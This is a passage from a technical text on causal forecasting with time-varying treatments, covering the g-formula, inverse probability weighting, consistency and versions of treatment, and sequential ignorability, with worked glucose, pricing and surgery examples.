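Let the forecast date be $t = 0$ and the plan be $a = (a_1, a_2)$. The derivation begins with potential outcomes and replaces them one step at a time with recorded values:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& p(V_1(a) = v_1, V_2(a) = v_2 \mid H_0) \\
&= p(V_1(a) = v_1, V_2(a) = v_2 \mid H_0, A_1 = a_1) && \text{(i)} \\
&= p(V_1 = v_1 \mid H_0, A_1 = a_1)\; p(V_2(a) = v_2 \mid H_0, A_1 = a_1, V_1 = v_1) && \text{(ii)} \\
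&= p(V_1 = v_1 \mid H_0, A_1 = a_1)\; p(V_2(a) = v_2 \mid H_0, A_1 = a_1, V_1 = v_1, A_2 = a_2) && \text{(iii)} \\
&= p(V_1 = v_1 \mid H_0, A_1 = a_1)\; p(V_2 = v_2 \mid H_0, A_1 = a_1, V_1 = v_1, A_2 = a_2) && \text{(iv)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Line (i) uses ignorability at step 1. Among people with the same history, those who took the value $a_1$ have the same potential outcomes, on average, as everybody else, so we can look at them alone. Line (ii) splits the joint probability into two factors and uses consistency at step 1. These people took $a_1$, so their recorded $V_1$ is $V_1(a)$. Line (iii) uses ignorability at step 2, where the history now includes $v_1$. Line (iv) uses consistency at step 2. Positivity makes the conditional probabilities in (i) and (iii) well defined, since we cannot condition on an event that never happens.

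Only recorded quantities remain. Summing over $l_1$ and $l_2$ gives the formula for $h = 2$. For a longer plan, the last factor still contains the potential outcomes of all remaining steps. We apply the same moves to it, using consistency to split off the next step and then ignorability to add the next planned value to the conditions. After $h$ rounds, no potential outcomes are left.

Robins thought of such a record as a series of randomised trials. In Richardson and Rotnitzky's setting, a patient may receive a drug at each of two times, and a doctor takes a yes-or-no measurement in between. There is one trial at the first time and four at the second, one for each combination of first treatment and measurement. The odds of treatment can differ between these four trials. If treatment was not randomised, the analyst has to hope that the recorded measurements explain the doctors' choices well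 enough for the record to resemble a series of randomised trials.

The formula depends on the order of events within a step. Here $A_s$ comes first, and $L_s$ is a response to it. UC Davis' *G-Methods for Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) and *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (Zare, Zare and colleagues, 2026) put $L$ before $A$, which changes the formula because a covariate measured just before the treatment belongs to the history on which the treatment depends. A table of daily data often does not show which order is right. If a shop sets its afternoon price after counting the morning's visitors, the visitor count belongs in $H_{s-1}$, and treating it as a response to the price leaves a confounder unadjusted.

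### Exercising at two steps

This example uses invented probabilities. People with the same history may exercise at each of two steps, and their glucose is measured after each step. Each reading is either high or normal, and there are no other covariates, so $V_s = Y_s$.

- At step 1, a coin flip decides who exercises. The probability that $Y_1$ is high is 0.5 without exercise and 0.3 with it.
- At step 2, people exercise with probability 0.8 if $Y_1$ was high and 0.2 if it was normal.
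- After a high $Y_1$, the probability that $Y_2$ is high is 0.8 without exercise at step 2 and 0.6 with it. After a normal $Y_1$, it is 0.3 without exercise and 0.1 with it.

The first reading is a time-varying confounder for exercise at step 2 and a mediator for exercise at step 1. The three assumptions hold. Only the first reading influences the second decision, and at either value of that reading, some people exercise and others do not.

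To find the probability that $Y_2$ is high, the g-formula averages over $Y_1$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{always exercise:} \quad & 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.25 \\
\text{never exercise:} \quad & 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55
\end{aligned}
$$

The effect of always exercising compared with never exercising is $-0.30$. The calculation does not use the 0.8 and 0.2 that describe how people in the record behaved. Those numbers would affect a comparison of people in the record who exercised twice with those who never exercised, because people who exercise at step 2 are more likely than others to have just had a high reading.

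Exercising only at step 1 gives a risk of $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.45$, and exercising only at step 2 gives 0.35. The first session therefore lowers the risk by 0.10 and the second lowers it by 0.20. A regression that adjusts for $Y_1$ in the ordinary way estimates a reduction of 0.20 for the second session but zero for the first, because people with the same first reading and the same choice at step 2 have the same probability of a high $Y_2$ whether or not they exercised at step 1.

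The formula gives probabilities for the whole path as well as for the last step. For example, the probability of at least one high reading is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.37$ for people who always exercise and $1 - 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.65$ for people who never do.

The g-formula also covers rules that choose each action from the history. The "g" stands for "generalized" treatment regimes. For a rule, we replace $a_s$ with $g_s(H_{s-1})$ in each factor. If everybody exercises at step 1, and at step 2 only after a high reading, the probability that $Y_2$ is high is $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.39$.

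### Working backwards, and weighting

The same answer comes from a chain of averages that starts at the last step. For the mean of the final outcome, define

$$Q_{t+h}(H_{t+h-1}) = E[Y_{t+h} \mid H_{t+h-1}, A_{t+h} = a_{t+h}]$$

and then, for each earlier step,

$$Q_s(H_{s-1}) = E[Q_{s+1}(H_s) \mid H_{s-1}, A_s = a_s].$$

The last result, $Q_{t+1}(H_t)$, is the mean of $Y_{t+h}$ under the plan. It agrees with the g-formula because each expectation is a sum over $(l_s, y_s)$ weighted by $p(l_s, y_s \mid H_{s-1}, A_s = a_s)$, so writing out the nested expectations gives the same product. In the exercise example, $Q_2$ is 0.6 after a high reading and 0.1 after a normal one, and weighting these by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, gives $Q_1 = 0.25$. With real data, each $Q_s$ is estimated by a regression whose target is the prediction from the regression for step $s+1$, so the analyst doesn't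 have to model the covariates. Statisticians call this iterated conditional expectation g-computation, as in *Empirical sandwich variance estimator for iterated conditional expectation g-computation* (2023).

Weighting instead models how the planned covariate came about. Each case that followed the plan counts in inverse proportion to its probability of doing so:

$$E[Y_{t+h}(a) \mid H_t] = E\left[\, Y_{t+h} \prod_{s=t+1}^{t+h} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_s = a_s\}}{p(A_s \mid H_{s-1})} \;\middle|\; H_t \right],$$

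where $\mathbf{1}\{A_s = a_s\}$ is 1 if the covariate matched the plan at step $s$ and 0 otherwise. To see that this agrees with the g-formula, write the probability of a recorded path as

$$\prod_{s=t+1}^{t+h} p(A_s \mid H_{s-1})\; p(L_s, Y_s \mid H_{s-1}, A_s).$$

The weights cancel the first factor at every step, and the indicators keep only the paths on which the covariate followed the plan. This leaves the product in the g-formula.

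In the exercise example, someone who exercised at step 1 and again after a normal reading had a probability of $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ of doing both, so that person gets a weight of 10 and counts as ten people.

| Plan followed | First reading | People | High second readings | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted high readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exercise | High | 120 | 72 | 2.5 | 300 | 180 |
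| Always exercise | Normal | 70 | 7 | 10 | 700 | 70 |
| Never exercise | High | 50 | 40 | 10 | 500 | 400 |
| Never exercise | Normal | 200 | 60 | 2.5 | 500 | 150 |

After weighting, 250 of the 1,000 people who always exercise have high readings, as do 550 of the 1,000 who never exercise, matching the earlier 0.25 and 0.55. Among people who always exercise, the weighting also restores the 30% high and 70% normal first readings that exercise at step 1 produces. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe the weighted group as a pseudo-population in which the history does not influence the treatment, so association is causation.

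### When the probabilities are estimates

The three forms agree if the probabilities are exact, but an analyst has to estimate them, and each form is vulnerable to different errors. The product form needs a model of every covariate and outcome. The number of possible histories grows so quickly with the horizon that programs usually simulate a sample instead of summing over all of them. *Evaluating natural course performance in parametric g-formula* (Lu, Picciotto and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The analyst fits a model for each variable given the past, then simulates a group of people step by step with no intervention, which gives the "natural course". A second simulation sets the exposure at each step to its planned value, and the difference in outcomes between the two simulations is the estimated effect.

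The simulated natural course provides a check, because it should match what happened. Lu and colleagues reviewed 86 studies that used the method and found that 63 reported comparing the two, but only 25 reported the comparison for every variable at every time. They then fitted 20 sets of models to records of 9,288 Detroit car workers exposed to metalworking fluids. Seventeen of the sets reproduced deaths from cardiovascular disease well, but they varied widely in how well they simulated exposure and employment. Forecasters have the same problem with backtests, which score only the paths that occurred.

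Small errors can also create an effect where there is none. In the factory example, the two jobs differ in both the share of workers who stay and the death rate among stayers, and these differences cancel exactly. Simple models of both, such as logistic regressions, generally cannot reproduce an exact cancellation. With enough data, an analyst will conclude that dust affects deaths even though it does not. Richardson and Rotnitzky call this the "null paradox", and it led Robins to develop alternatives, including the weighting approach.

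Weighting becomes unstable when a planned value was rare for some histories, because a few cases then carry very large weights. Doubly robust methods combine outcome models with models of the planned covariate and approach the right answer if either set is correct. Poulos (2026), in *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks*, tested one in simulations and found it approximately unbiased. Sequential g-computation, which relies on outcome models alone, was substantially biased when it used an ensemble of standard machine learning methods and the treatment rule responded to the patient's history.

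### Plans on a causal graph

Judea Pearl reached the same formula from causal graphs. If a graph contains every common cause of its variables, their joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given the variables with arrows into it. To intervene on a variable, we delete its factor and set the variable to the chosen value in the remaining factors. Pearl calls the result the truncated factorisation. For a time series, we delete $p(a_s \mid H_{s-1})$ at every step of the plan, which leaves the product in the g-formula. Robins wrote $f(y \mid g = (a_1, a_2))$ for the outcome under a plan, and Pearl later replaced "g =" with "do".

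The derivation on a graph is immediate if the record contains every variable, but records seldom do. Pearl and Robins (1995), in *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables*, asked when the recorded variables are enough. Their example concerns AIDS patients who receive bactrim, a drug that prevents a form of pneumonia, at two times. Doctors chose the first dose partly from the patient's earlier history of pneumonia, which is missing from the record. They chose the second dose after seeing whether pneumonia had occurred since the first. Pneumonia does not affect survival, because doctors can treat it, but it reflects the state of the immune system, which does affect survival and is also unrecorded.

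Pearl and Robins' test takes the doses one at a time. For each dose, we delete the arrows that leave it and the arrows that enter any later dose. We then check whether earlier doses and recorded variables that the dose does not affect block every remaining path between it and survival. The first dose passes without any adjustment. Its only remaining path to survival runs through the unrecorded history, pneumonia and the immune system, and pneumonia is a common effect on that path, which blocks it as long as we do not condition on pneumonia. The second dose passes if we adjust for pneumonia and the first dose. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the doses, $z$ for pneumonia and $y$ for survival, the answer is

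$$P(y \mid do(x_1), do(x_2)) = \sum_z P(y \mid z, x_1, x_2)\, P(z \mid x_1).$$

This is the two-step g-formula for survival, and it is correct even though two causes are missing from the record. But $P(z \mid x_1)$ is not the effect of the first dose on pneumonia, because the unrecorded history influences both the dose and pneumonia. A record can therefore be enough to determine the outcome at the end of a plan but not the outcomes at earlier steps. The condition stated earlier for sequential ignorability is stricter than the final outcome alone requires, because a what-if forecast usually covers every step of the horizon.

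Adjusting for more covariates does not always help. Pearl and Robins give a graph in which adjusting for a harmless-looking variable at the first step leaves no valid set of variables for the second. They prove that we can avoid this problem by choosing, at each step, a sufficient set from which we cannot drop any variable. Their test is sufficient but not necessary, so the effects of some plans that fail it can still be identified from the data. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) extends the graphical approach to rules.

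### Whether the past still applies

So far the derivation has concerned a single population, with the same probabilities in the record as under the plan. A forecast adds a gap in time. The record ends at $t$, and every factor in the formula belongs to a later step. To fill them in, we need a fourth assumption, that the one-step relations of the past still hold over the horizon:

$$p_{\text{future}}(l_s, y_s \mid H_{s-1}, A_s = a_s) = p_{\text{past}}(l_s, y_s \mid H_{s-1}, A_s = a_s), \qquad s = t+1, \dots, t+h.$$

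The assumption does not cover how people choose the covariate, because the formula does not include the probability of that choice. If a campaign persuades nearly everyone in the exercise example to exercise at step 2, the answers remain 0.25 and 0.55, whereas an ordinary forecast would change.

Changes in the other relations do matter, but they can cause different errors in the forecast risks and the estimated effect. Suppose that holiday meals raise the probability of a high first reading from 0.5 to 0.7 without exercise and from 0.3 to 0.5 with it. The true risks become 0.35 for always exercising and 0.65 for never exercising, so a forecast from the old record is 0.10 too low for both plans, but the effect is still $-0.30$. If instead a new drug cuts the probability of a second high reading after a first one to 0.4, with or without exercise, the risks become 0.19 and 0.35. The effect is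 then $-0.16$, about half the estimate from the old record.

Little work has set out the conditions for carrying effects forward in time. Most research on transferring effects moves them from a trial to a different population in the same period. Forastiere and colleagues address this gap, using Covid restrictions in US states as their example. After the first wave in spring 2020, officials wanted to know whether the same restrictions would work in the second. By then, people's behaviour and the number of infections had changed, partly because of the spring restrictions.

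Forastiere and colleagues split the stability assumption into two parts. First, places with the same covariates must have the same distribution of potential outcomes in the past and the future, so the covariates must include everything that changes over time and alters the effect. Second, the covariates must keep evolving from their own past and from past policy as they did in the record. An analyst can then simulate the covariates forward and apply the past outcome relation to the simulated values. An extended positivity condition also requires the simulated histories to stay within the range of histories on record. A second wave with more infections than any state had in the first would violate this condition.

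People often make a simpler assumption, that a policy will have the same effect as last time. Forastiere and colleagues show that this is right for a one-off policy when the covariates that alter the effect have no trend and don't respond to earlier policies, and the policy applies to the same places as before.

A forecaster that learns from one shop also needs stability within the record. With only one series, past weeks take the place of the many people in a medical study, and each estimated probability pools weeks from different seasons and years. A longer record supplies more weeks, but it also includes older ones, when customers may have responded to prices differently.

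## Consistency and what it means to set a covariate

The derivation of the g-formula used consistency at every step to replace an outcome under the plan with a recorded one. If someone's heart rate was 107 and the plan sets it to 107, their recorded glucose is their glucose under the plan only if imposing a heart rate of 107 has the same effect on glucose as the recorded 107 did. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* describes this condition as receiving a level of treatment having the same result as choosing it.

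In *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins split consistency into two parts. First, the analyst must describe the intervention precisely enough for it to have one outcome. In their invented case, Zeus gains 20 kg by the age of 40. If he gains it by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he does not. "A gain of 20 kg" therefore does not determine his outcome. Second, the intervention must occur in the data. Suppose researchers define a heart transplant as one by a surgeon who has done at least ten in five years, but every surgeon on record has done between five and nine. The recorded outcomes can then be used for the treatment they defined only if the extra experience makes no difference.

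The description of a plan cannot be completely precise and does not need to be. A plan to run round a park need not give the direction, because experts agree that the direction doesn't matter. Hernán and Robins ask for a description in which "no meaningful vagueness remains", and they admit that only expert agreement can settle whether a description meets that standard.

### A dose, a price and a heart rate

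A drug dose comes close to the ideal, because ten milligrams have much the same effect on the body whether a doctor, a protocol or a coin flip determined the dose. Problems arise mostly when the recorded value is something other than the dose the patient took, such as the dose prescribed.

A price is nearly as clear, as long as customers respond to the number alone. Suppose a shop has only ever cut ice cream from 5 to 4 euros with posters in the window and a freezer by the door. The recorded 4 euros then includes the effect of the posters and the freezer, and a planner who only changes the label will sell less than the forecast. The posters are part of how the shop carries out the cut, whereas the hot weekends in the earlier promotion example are a confounder. Customers may also react to the reason for a cut. They may stay away if they think the shop is clearing old stock, or wait if they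 expect a deeper cut next week.

Heart rate is the hard case, because nobody sets it directly. Exercise, fear, fever and some drugs raise it, but they affect glucose differently. Moderate exercise usually lowers glucose because working muscles take it up. Fear releases adrenaline, which makes the liver release glucose. Fever makes the body respond less to insulin. Atropine, which doctors give for a slow heartbeat, speeds up the heart with little effect on glucose. The instruction "107 beats per minute for an hour" does not specify which of these causes raises the heart rate.

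### What a mixture of versions estimates

Statisticians call these different routes to the same value **versions of treatment**. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write the potential outcome as $Y(a, k)$, where $k$ is the version. Consistency then means that if the covariate was $a$ and came about by version $k$, the recorded outcome is $Y(a, k)$. The simpler $Y(a)$ has a single value only if every version of $a$ leads to the same outcome.

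When versions differ and the record does not identify them, a forecast averages over them. For one step, if the history accounts for everything that influences both the version and the outcome,

$$E[Y \mid H_t, A = a] = \sum_k E[Y(a,k) \mid H_t]\; p(k \mid H_t, A = a).$$

The table uses invented effects and shares, chosen so that the average matches the −5.0 mg/dL that Isaac and colleagues reported for heart rate.

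| Cause of the high heart rate | Share of recorded hours at 107 | Effect on glucose (mg/dL) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 60% | −12 | −7.2 |
| Fear | 30% | +6 | +1.8 |
| Fever | 10% | +4 | +0.4 |
| All | 100% | | −5.0 |

No version has an effect of −5.0. Someone planning a bike ride should expect −12, and someone dreading an exam should expect +6. The average also depends on the mix of versions. It is +0.4 in a group where fear causes 60% of the high readings and exercise 30%, even though each version has the same effect as before. Atropine isn't in the table because nobody in this record took it, so the data contain no information about its effect.

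Other inputs can also change the mix of causes. Suppose 5% of the exercise hours and 90% of the fear and fever hours contain no steps. Then, among hours at 107 without steps, 69% are due to fear, 23% to fever and 8% to exercise, and the average effect is +4.2. The plans in the glucose study raised heart rate and left steps as recorded. If the person was sitting still, those inputs fit an hour of fear or fever better than an hour of exercise.

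An average over versions can still be useful, for example to a patient who must decide on surgery but cannot choose the surgeon. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that the usual adjustment formula gives the effect of treating everyone, with each person receiving the version they would have received anyway. The analyst doesn't need to know who got which version, but must adjust for anything that influences both the treatment and the version.

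Their numerical example has two surgeons and two health plans, and each plan covers half the population. Without surgery, 50% of patients do well. With surgery, 70% do well under surgeon 1 and 90% under surgeon 2. In one plan, 20% of members have surgery, and surgeon 1 performs 42% of the operations. In the other, 60% have surgery, and surgeon 1 performs 72%. If everyone had surgery, surgeon 1 would operate on 57% of the population and 78.6% would do well, an effect of 28.6 percentage points. Comparing patients with and without surgery gives 27.1 points, because most surgical patients belong to the plan that uses the weaker surgeon more. Adjusting for the plan gives 28.6, even though the plan affects health only through the surgery and the choice of surgeon.

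VanderWeele and Hernán point out that when a plan has several steps, the version of the treatment at one time may confound the treatment at a later time, and the analyst then needs data on the version. For example, a fever that raises heart rate at noon will probably still be raising both heart rate and glucose at one o'clock, whereas a fright will not.

If nobody recorded the version of the treatment, an analyst can still assess how much it might matter. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a method for this with made-up data on golf. On a short hole, 10% of the golfers who putt their second shot finish under par, compared with 1% of those who chip it. Better golfers putt more often, and under assumed limits on how much skill explains, the effect of putting is between 5 and 43 percentage points. But golfers putt when the ball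 has landed on the green, and the ball's position is a version of the treatment. Knaeble and colleagues therefore subtract a second bias, $K$, which is the gain from putting where it happens naturally rather than on instruction, minus the same gain for chipping. They consider a $K$ of at least 5 points plausible, which would bring the lower limit down to zero.

The same subtraction works for the heart rate table. If a drug that doesn't affect glucose imposed the heart rate of 107, the natural outcome would be 5.0 mg/dL below the imposed one. If the outcome at the usual heart rate has no such gap, $K$ is −5.0 and the effect of the drug is $-5.0 - (-5.0) = 0$. But $K$ comes from knowledge of the subject, not from the record.

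### Whether obesity has an effect

Epidemiologists have argued about such variables for years, mostly over body weight. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) objected to observational studies that estimated a strong effect of obesity on mortality. These studies did not specify how anyone would change people's body mass index (weight divided by height squared), and different methods may lead to different mortality in the same person at the same index. In their view, the studies therefore violate consistency, and "the effect of obesity" has no definite meaning without a specified intervention.

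One reply is that it is worth knowing that many deaths would not occur if obese people somehow lost weight, even if nobody can say how. Hernán and Robins answer in *Causal Inference* that an unnamed intervention may be absurd. For example, comparing obese and non-obese people at age 40 corresponds to a trial that makes people thin overnight, which almost never happens. The confounders also depend on the intervention, so an analyst who has not decided between diet, exercise and a pill cannot know which covariates to adjust for. Hernán and Robins accept that how a covariate reached its value is sometimes irrelevant. If the outcome is whether an employer who has seen a photograph invites the applicant to an interview, how the applicant became obese may not matter. Researchers may also be willing to assume that it doesn't matter which drug lowered a patient's blood pressure.

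Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, a reply to Hernán and Taubman's paper that reuses their title, argues that $P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{obesity}))$ is well defined even if no one can carry out the intervention. The *do* refers to a minimal change that sets obesity and leaves everything else alone, as if nature had altered the fat content of a muscle. The side effects of diet and exercise are effects of those methods, not of obesity, and an analyst can define a separate operator for each method. Pearl compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre, which affects how bumpy the ride is even though nobody can change it without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas. In the structural account, consistency is a theorem and cannot fail, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing.

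Pearl also argues that effects of the state itself are useful because they carry over from one policy to another. If research showed that smoking did not cause cancer, we could conclude without a separate study that a cigarette tax would not reduce cancer. An effect of advertising does not carry over in this way because it depends on who responds to the advertisements.

Heart rate shows how far the two positions differ. Suppose that a faster heartbeat does nothing to glucose and that exercise lowers glucose entirely through the muscles. Pearl's $do(\text{heart rate} = 107)$ then speeds up a seated person's heart while they stay seated, and its effect on glucose is zero. The recorded association comes from exercise, fear and fever. Pearl would call these confounders, and would record them and adjust for them. Hernán and Taubman would treat them as versions of the treatment, and would replace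 "107 beats per minute" with something like "cycle for half an hour", which has an effect of −12 in the table. On either view, the −5.0 is not the effect of setting a heart rate.

Pearl is right that the question is meaningful and its answer useful. Knowing that the effect is zero would tell a user not to take a heart-racing drug to lower glucose. But that user cannot put $do(\text{heart rate} = 107)$ into practice without picking a method, and every available method has side effects. Hernán and Taubman's demand is more useful for planning, and Pearl's notation can meet it by naming the action, as in $do(\text{cycling})$. Pearl agrees that a loosely specified action such as "exercise at least half an hour each day" generally produces a range of values instead of a single one. So anyone who types a path into a forecaster should first be able to name the action that would produce it, and then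 check that the same action produced similar paths in the record.

### Coarse time steps

A single value recorded for a time step can cover different versions of a covariate. An average heart rate of 107 over an hour can mean a steady 107, which could be a brisk walk, or twenty minutes at 161 and forty at 80, which could be a hard sprint session. Ten units of insulin in a day may be one injection or two of five, and an average daily price of 4 euros may be 5 euros in the morning and 3 in the evening.

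VanderWeele and Hernán work out what an analyst estimates after coarsening an exposure in this way. They compare people who exercise for at least 30 minutes with people who exercise less. If the covariates account for confounding of the exact number of minutes, the result equals that of a trial in which each person in one arm gets a number of minutes drawn at random from similar people who exercised for 30 or more, and each person in the other arm gets one drawn at random from similar people who exercised for less. A daily price works the same way. If the shop has always reached its 4-euro average with evening discounts, the forecast for a planned 4 euros is for evening discounts and may be wrong for a flat price. Shorter steps leave less room for such differences. The five-minute steps in the glucose study leave little, but they still don't distinguish a fright from climbing a flight of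 stairs.

### When one unit's plan affects another

Consistency is often assumed together with a second condition. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains that Donald Rubin's "stable unit treatment value assumption" requires an exposure to have the same effect however it came about, and its effect on one individual not to depend on the exposure of others. A violation of the second part is called **interference**. VanderWeele and Hernán note that the notation $Y(a)$ conceals both parts, because it has no place for the version of the treatment or for anyone else's treatment.

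One person's heart rate hardly affects another's glucose, but shops compete for the same customers. Suppose a chain has ten branches and has only ever run promotions in one branch at a time. Each promotion sold 100 extra tubs at that branch, but 60 of those were sales lost by the other branches. A model that forecasts each branch's sales from its own prices will predict 100 extra tubs per promotion. If the chain now plans a promotion in all ten branches at once, the forecasts will add up to 1,000 extra tubs. The real gain is about 400, because the branches can no longer draw customers from each other.

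The potential outcome for a branch therefore has to depend on the prices in all ten branches, and the plan has to list those prices. Effects that carry over from one step to the next within a single branch don't require this change, because the plan already covers every step and the g-formula conditions on the history.

### The case for consistency in SSM-CGM

Isaac and colleagues state consistency for the whole planned path and give two reasons why it should hold in their glucose study. The first is that objective sensors measure heart rate, breathing rate and glucose, so recorded and planned values are on the same scale. This is a good reason to trust the numbers, apart from the inferred meal flags, but consistency also requires the events behind the numbers to match. A perfect sensor would show the same heart rate of 107 for a cyclist and for someone who has just had a fright, but the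 effects on glucose could still differ.

The second reason is that when the plan equals the recorded path, the forecast under the plan reduces to the model's standard forecast. This is true of any program that returns the same output for the same input. The barometer forecaster has this property, yet its storm forecast is wrong when someone sets the mercury. Consistency equates the potential outcome $Y(a)$ with the recorded outcome $Y$. That equation does not involve a forecaster, so comparing two runs of the model cannot support it.

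Isaac and colleagues say that the assumptions are formally untestable from observational data and describe their what-if results as "hypothesis-generating". Their remark that people can plan activities but not minute-by-minute heart rate is a better guide to consistency than either of their arguments, because it means that a user cannot impose a path of heart rates. A user could impose the scheduled exercise they propose as a future input. Rides differ in pace and length, so a planned ride would still have multiple versions, but its forecast would at least draw on recorded rides.

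## Sequential ignorability and hidden common causes

A scheduled bike ride is a better-defined plan than a path of heart rates, but data on past rides can still mislead. If people ride mainly on days when they feel well, and their glucose is lower on those days anyway, riding will seem to lower glucose more than it does. Sequential ignorability rules out such cases by requiring that, among people with the same history who have followed the plan so far, the covariate's next value is independent of the outcomes they would have under the plan.

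### Checking the condition on a causal graph

In the earlier example of two exercise sessions, a coin flip decides the first session, $A_1$. The first glucose reading, $Y_1$, affects both the second session, $A_2$, and the second reading, $Y_2$. To check the condition, we take the sessions in order, list the back-door paths from each one to the later readings, and see whether the history blocks them.

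Only the coin flip influences $A_1$, so $A_1$ has no back-door path. $A_2$ has one, $A_2 \leftarrow Y_1 \rightarrow Y_2$. By the second session, $Y_1$ is part of the history, and comparing people with the same first reading blocks the path. Sequential ignorability therefore holds at both steps.

Variables that nobody recorded may or may not break it, depending on where their arrows go.

| Unrecorded variable | What it affects | Does the condition hold? |
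|---|---|---|
| Insulin sensitivity | $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ | Yes |
| A training schedule | $A_1$ and $A_2$ | Yes |
| A cold that starts after the first reading | $A_2$ and $Y_2$ | No |
| A bad night's sleep, with insulin sensitivity also unrecorded | $Y_1$ and $A_2$ | No |

Insulin sensitivity, the strength of the body's response to insulin, affects the readings, but it affects the second session only through $Y_1$, which the history contains. Dickerman and colleagues rely on a graph of this kind in their analysis of HIV treatment. They allow unrecorded variables to affect both the CD4 count and the risk of death, but assume that these variables don't affect treatment directly, so the graph has no arrow from them to treatment. The training schedule links $A_1$ to $Y_2$ through $A_2$, but this is harmless because the plan sets $A_2$ and so removes the schedule's influence on it.

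The cold opens the path $A_2 \leftarrow \text{cold} \rightarrow Y_2$, and nothing in the history blocks it. The bias from the bad night is harder to spot, because the bad night does not affect $Y_2$ directly. Among people with the same first reading, those who slept badly have better insulin sensitivity on average, for the same reason that the factory workers who stayed after starting in dust were sturdier. If bad sleepers also tend to skip the second session, the people who skip will do better than expected, and exercise will look less useful than it is. Adjusting for $Y_1$ creates this bias, but leaving it out would reopen the original back-door path.

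### Baseline ignorability and Granger non-causality

A stronger condition treats the whole path as if somebody had chosen it at the forecast date:

$$\big(V_{t+1}(a), \dots, V_{t+h}(a)\big) \perp A_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t.$$

This is baseline ignorability. It holds for a schedule drawn by lottery, or for a price list that a shop prints in advance from recorded information and never revises. It fails when there is feedback, meaning that earlier outcomes affect later choices. In the exercise example, 30% of people would have a high first reading if they exercised, but of the 190 people who did exercise both times, 120 (63%) had one. The recorded path is therefore informative about the potential outcomes, even though sequential ignorability holds.

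Baseline ignorability implies sequential ignorability along the plan, but not the reverse. Sequential ignorability justifies the g-formula, which updates the history at every step. Under baseline ignorability, direct conditioning is also justified because it gives the same result as the g-formula.

Granger non-causality can be mistaken for either condition. The economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that one series causes another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the rest of the record allows. This definition concerns only prediction, so a falling barometer "causes" storms under it. Testing whether the outcome Granger-causes the planned covariate is still useful because it can detect feedback. If past glucose helps to predict heart rate once past heart rate is known, that is a reason to doubt baseline ignorability.

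Finding that outcomes do not Granger-cause the plan does not rule out hidden common causes. Suppose hot days come at random, and a shop runs promotions mostly on hot days. Yesterday's sales then carry no information about today's promotion, so sales do not Granger-cause promotions, yet heat still confounds the effect of promotions on sales. In the exercise example, by contrast, sequential ignorability holds even though the first reading strongly predicts the second session. The baseline condition follows only when sequential ignorability holds and neither outcomes nor other covariates predict the plan over the horizon.

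### One name for two conditions

Frauen, Hess and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Over Time*, state sequential ignorability in its usual machine-learning form. The treatment at each time is independent of the potential outcomes given the history at that time, which grows as treatment continues. They warn that adjusting only for the initial history is generally not enough when a plan lasts more than one step.

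Isaac and colleagues' glucose study uses the same name for something else. Under the heading "Sequential Ignorability (No Unmeasured Confounding)", Isaac and colleagues give as their equation 29, in the notation used here,

$$Y_{t+1:t+h}(a) \perp a_{t+1:t+h} \mid H_t.$$

The equation covers the whole path at once and conditions only on the history at the forecast date, so it is the baseline condition. (Read literally, $a$ is a fixed list of numbers and so is independent of everything. The equation has content only if $a$ stands for the recorded path.) A few lines earlier, Isaac and colleagues write out the g-formula with a history that grows step by step, which needs only the weaker condition, and then replace it with a single pass through the network. Equation 29 justifies that replacement, but a reader who goes by the heading will think the weaker condition is enough.

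The stronger condition is hard to defend for glucose, because glucose can affect the covariates within the forecast hour. People may stop exercising after a low reading, like the cyclist in the earlier example, and low glucose triggers the release of adrenaline, which speeds up the heart. The meal flags, which are part of the planned path in this study, come from the glucose curve.

### What counts as the history

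On paper, $H_{s-1}$ contains everything on record. A forecaster adjusts only for what it receives and uses, and that can be much less.

**The window is finite.** A long run makes muscles more sensitive to insulin for a day or two, and it may also lead the runner to rest the next day. A model that reads 12 hours of data cannot adjust for a run 30 hours ago. Isaac and colleagues' mean absolute error fell from 5.97 mg/dL with 12 hours of history to 5.66 with 24 and 5.40 with 48, so older readings carry information about glucose. These errors don't show whether older readings also explain heart rate, which is what matters for confounding.

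**Steps can be too coarse.** Suppose that at full price a shop sells 40 tubs of ice cream in the morning and 40 in the afternoon on slow days, and 60 and 60 on busy days. Half of all days are slow. After seeing the morning's sales, the manager cuts the afternoon price on 80% of slow days and 20% of busy ones, and each cut sells 10 extra tubs. With half-day records, we can recover this effect by comparing afternoons that followed similar mornings. In daily records, days with a cut average 98 tubs and days without one average 112, so the cut appears to reduce sales by 14. The daily total combines morning and afternoon sales, so we can't adjust for the morning sales that influenced the price, and data from earlier days can't fix this.

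**Measurements arrive late or not at all.** Isaac and colleagues fill gaps by repeating the last value, so during a gap the model uses an old reading while the wearer still reacts to how they feel. Data revisions cause a related problem. Officials who closed schools acted on that week's case counts, which an archive of corrected counts no longer shows. When outcomes are missing, the analysis needs a further condition. Of Dickerman and colleagues' 6,707 veterans, 2,364 went 12 months without a blood test and left the analysis, which therefore relies on the assumption that they faced the same risk as otherwise similar veterans who stayed.

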